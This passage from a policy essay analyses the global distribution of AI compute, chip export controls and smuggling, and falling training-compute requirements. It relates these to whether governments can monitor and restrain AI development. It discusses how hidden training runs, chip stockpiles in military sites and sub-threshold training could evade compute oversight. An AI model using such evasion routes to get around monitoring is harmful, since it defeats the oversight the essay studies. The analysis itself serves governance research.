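If all four grow as forecast, they will together have about 3 million H100e in early 2028, less than the 3.7 million expected at Meta's Hyperion site alone. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be around 110 million by then, and the four foreign sites would hold less than 3 per cent of it.

An inspector would have to approach different people at each site. The US government could demand records about Batam from Oracle, but would need Indonesia's permission to send anyone there. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 owns the chips, so the United Arab Emirates has authority over both the building and the chips' owner. The United States has authority over OpenAI and over which chips Nvidia may ship. Nusajaya, the largest of the four so far, is the hardest case because outsiders do not know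 for certain whose chips are there.

Building abroad can also help some regulators. The EU has the power to enter company premises only within its borders, which include Sines. However, the chips Microsoft uses there belong to Nscale.

### Cheap power and available power

Cheap electricity might seem to be AI's equivalent of the low wages that drew cotton manufacture to new regions, but its price has a fairly small effect on costs. Suppose a campus draws 1 GW all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour:

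1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $526 million a year

The campus costs about $25 billion, or $5 billion a year over five years. Halving the price of electricity would therefore cut the combined cost of the campus and its electricity by only about 5 per cent. But if a finished 1 GW campus had to wait for power, its idle chips would lose about $8 million in value a day. A six-month delay would cost nearly $1.5 billion, almost as much as three years of electricity.

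Developers therefore have a strong reason to build wherever they can get a gigawatt soonest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects regional shares of AI compute, lists Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power and Iberian solar power as attractions. It adds that some disused industrial sites in Germany and Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections, but says it is unclear whether a developer would get power faster in Europe than elsewhere.

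Permits and local opposition also affect where developers build, but the clearest examples are short moves, such as Texas developers choosing land outside city limits. A company that moved abroad to avoid local objections would need permits there too, and often an export licence for its chips.

Governments have their own reasons to want data centres at home. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would be more hesitant to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. The US government's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 provided a recent example of such a cut-off.

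Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have just under 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, with about 15 per cent in China, 5 per cent in Europe and 11 per cent elsewhere. The forecast counts announced projects, including 5 GW each in the UAE and India and 4 GW in South Korea, some of which companies may never build. Epoch AI puts the current American share at 72 per cent, so even with these projects counted, the forecast shows little dispersal. Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

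Compute outside the United States would still grow greatly. Europe 2031 expects a world total of about 370 GW in 2031. The 30 per cent outside the United States would be 111 GW, nearly four times the entire world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. It explains that this growth matters because a hidden training run needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, whatever share of the world's chips they represent.

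### How well do the chip controls work?

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Companies have evaded these controls much as British exporters evaded the ban on textile machinery. Smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of finished chips into China, and Huawei has obtained the parts separately.

*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for companies secretly acting on Huawei's behalf. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Exporters in the 1840s likewise shipped spinning machines in pieces.

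But Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia ships 23 million H100e. Across the range of Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's output is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar figure for 2026, about 4 per cent, by assuming very high Chinese production. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's estimate supports his figure.

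Chipmaking is much harder to copy than cotton spinning was. Samuel Slater rebuilt Arkwright's spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, but nobody could rebuild an advanced lithography machine that way. Without the best machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reportedly had a yield (the share of chips that work) of less than 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Blablová and Rahman say SMIC needs state support to cover the cost of its low yield.

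High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to allow exports to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. McGuire calculated that 3 million sales in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is also more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026.

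Like the British machine makers of the 1840s, Nvidia has pressed for the right to sell abroad. In 2025, Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump over the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, and warned that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion.

The controls also influence where Chinese companies compute. These companies are allowed to rent American chips through the cloud but not to own them, which gives them a reason to use data centres abroad that others own. McGuire knew of no large AI data centre outside China that was Chinese-owned and operated. The controls have therefore done more to limit new owners than to keep compute in one region.

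### The cost of becoming a major owner

Few organisations could afford enough compute to lead in AI, even without export controls. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An AI company can rent chips, as a small cotton spinner could rent a room with power, but renting enough chips to compete with Anthropic would cost billions of dollars a quarter.

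A wealthy government could pay that much, but it would be competing for scarce chips. Europe 2031 says factories are already making AI chips at close to full capacity, so more compute in Europe would mostly mean less in the United States.

New government owners could make an international agreement much harder to enforce. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. They might also keep chips in military data centres and refuse to let rivals inspect them. Even a state that had declared all its chips would then struggle to prove it.

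### Six times less compute each year

Cheaper training could weaken oversight without anyone building another large site. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that r is about 6. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3 × 10^24 in two years, a 36-fold reduction.

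Ho and colleagues first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

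The result is very sensitive to k. Two of the Llama families imply fourfold and fivefold savings a year, the third implies twentyfold savings, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. The next table applies different rates to a run of 10^26 operations, again assuming that chips sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Yearly saving | Operations needed after two years | H100e needed to finish in 100 days |
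|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 12 |

A cluster of 800 H100e would draw less than 1 MW if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Epoch AI already expects to miss many data centres a hundred times that size.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar rate in data on 809 models. They looked at the smallest model that could reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, or about sevenfold a year.

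When Ho and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. That figure is a poor guide to what an independent developer could do, because some small models are trained on the answers of larger ones, and their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger ones. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their estimate.

### Do small training runs gain as much?

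Some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed other research, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at that scale.

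Most of the explained gain at larger scales came from two changes that become more useful as compute grows. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other, which contributed much more, was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, which developers use now. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

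In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

These experiments suggest that the sixfold rate will slow as training runs get smaller, but they do not show when. A run of 3 × 10^24 operations is still 300,000 times larger than Patel and Han's. If the sixfold rate continued for six years, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2 × 10^21, which one H100 could complete in two months. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The small runs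 give good reason to doubt that this will happen so soon.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the problem barely affects companies' own estimates of their progress, because their compute grows only a few-fold between the models they compare. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would test this.

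Restrictions on compute could also change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has mostly favoured large runs. But it suggests that researchers with a long-term limit on compute might develop methods that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of them set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credited rapid progress in algorithms.

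By mid-2026 Sines and Batam each had more than the 29,000 H100e needed to finish such a run in 100 days, so either could have trained a model of this kind if its owner had known Anthropic's methods.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss some highly capable models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

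A lower threshold would also mean more work for officials. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements on AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring compute, and pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations. If so, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations, even after a threefold gain in efficiency since then. This is informed speculation, because Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

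Pre-training also accounts for only part of a model's capability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training results, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of later reinforcement learning. A small developer could therefore improve a model whose weights someone else had published, without paying for pre-training.

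Some AI companies are looking for other measures. OpenAI suggested that companies base common limits partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Responding in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks the measure is useful but that a limit based on it would need other safeguards. Unlike a count of chips, a company's pre-training loss cannot be estimated from a satellite image.

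### What large sites would still be for

Anthropic needs a lot of compute even though its training runs are small. At the end of 2025 it was using about 1.2 million H100e, enough for about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A run of 10^26 operations would have used about 2 per cent of that capacity. The company needs the rest to answer customers' requests, run experiments and do other training.

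The need for experiments is the best reason to think that large sites will stay important. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods. Some discoveries require training large models, and others require many chips at once. Restricting compute might therefore slow the progress that makes training cheaper.

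But a method that took a million chips to discover may need only a few hundred to use, and researchers can publish it or take it to their next job. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well as training, and have inspectors interview researchers regularly. He concedes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, much as British artisans emigrated despite the ban.

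Large sites can also keep their owners ahead. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Their data end in March 2025, however, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that methods have mattered more since then. A developer with less compute can eventually match an older model. If both start with the same methods, the delay is roughly:

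years behind = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(r)

A follower with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would be about two and a half years behind if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and more than six years behind if it improved twofold. The gap would grow if the leader kept adding compute and the follower did not. A government could use that time to strengthen its defences, for example by fixing software flaws that a newly capable model had revealed.

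Anyone who obtained a copy of the leader's model, however, would not have to wait at all.

### Cotton's causes and AI's

| | Cotton | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Main attraction of a new region | Low wages, where they outweighed lower output | Power that is available soon |
| Export controls | Smugglers and emigrants defeated them | They still limit Chinese production, despite smuggling |
| Life of the machines | Often decades | About five years |
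| Owners in new regions | Mostly local firms | A mix of American and local firms, often with American users |
| How knowledge spread | Skilled workers and machine makers | Papers, staff and published models |

AI compute could change location much faster than cotton manufacture did. When capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, more than 60 per cent of it is less than a year old. If the United States stopped installing chips while the world total kept growing at that rate, its share would fall from 72 to about 28 per cent in a year. The older American cotton states lost about two-thirds of their spindles over 15 years, from 1923 to 1938.

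However, buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips. When chips wear out or become obsolete, an owner can put new ones in the same building, just as many British mill owners added a steam engine beside an existing water wheel. This favours regions that already have large sites.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

If the United States keeps controlling the supply of advanced chips and can connect enough new power, it will probably still have at least 60 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028. More large sites will open abroad, but American companies will own or use many of them. A lower American share or a foreign site becoming the world's largest would count against this forecast. Stargate UAE could become the largest if Hyperion and the other large American projects fall well behind schedule.

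If the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory stay in place, Huawei will probably still produce less than a tenth as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Chinese memory production far above Epoch AI's estimates would be the clearest evidence against this. China could still come to own much more compute without making more chips if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell it millions of H200s.

The forecast that training will need less compute is less certain. If efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year for runs between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, then by the end of 2028 developers outside the leading companies should be able to match a late-2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 3 × 10^24. If they still need more than 10^25, efficiency will have improved about threefold a year or less. Open models offer a fair test, because outsiders can estimate their training compute from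 the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The test should exclude models that learned from a leading company's model, since they would make independent training appear to need less compute than it does.
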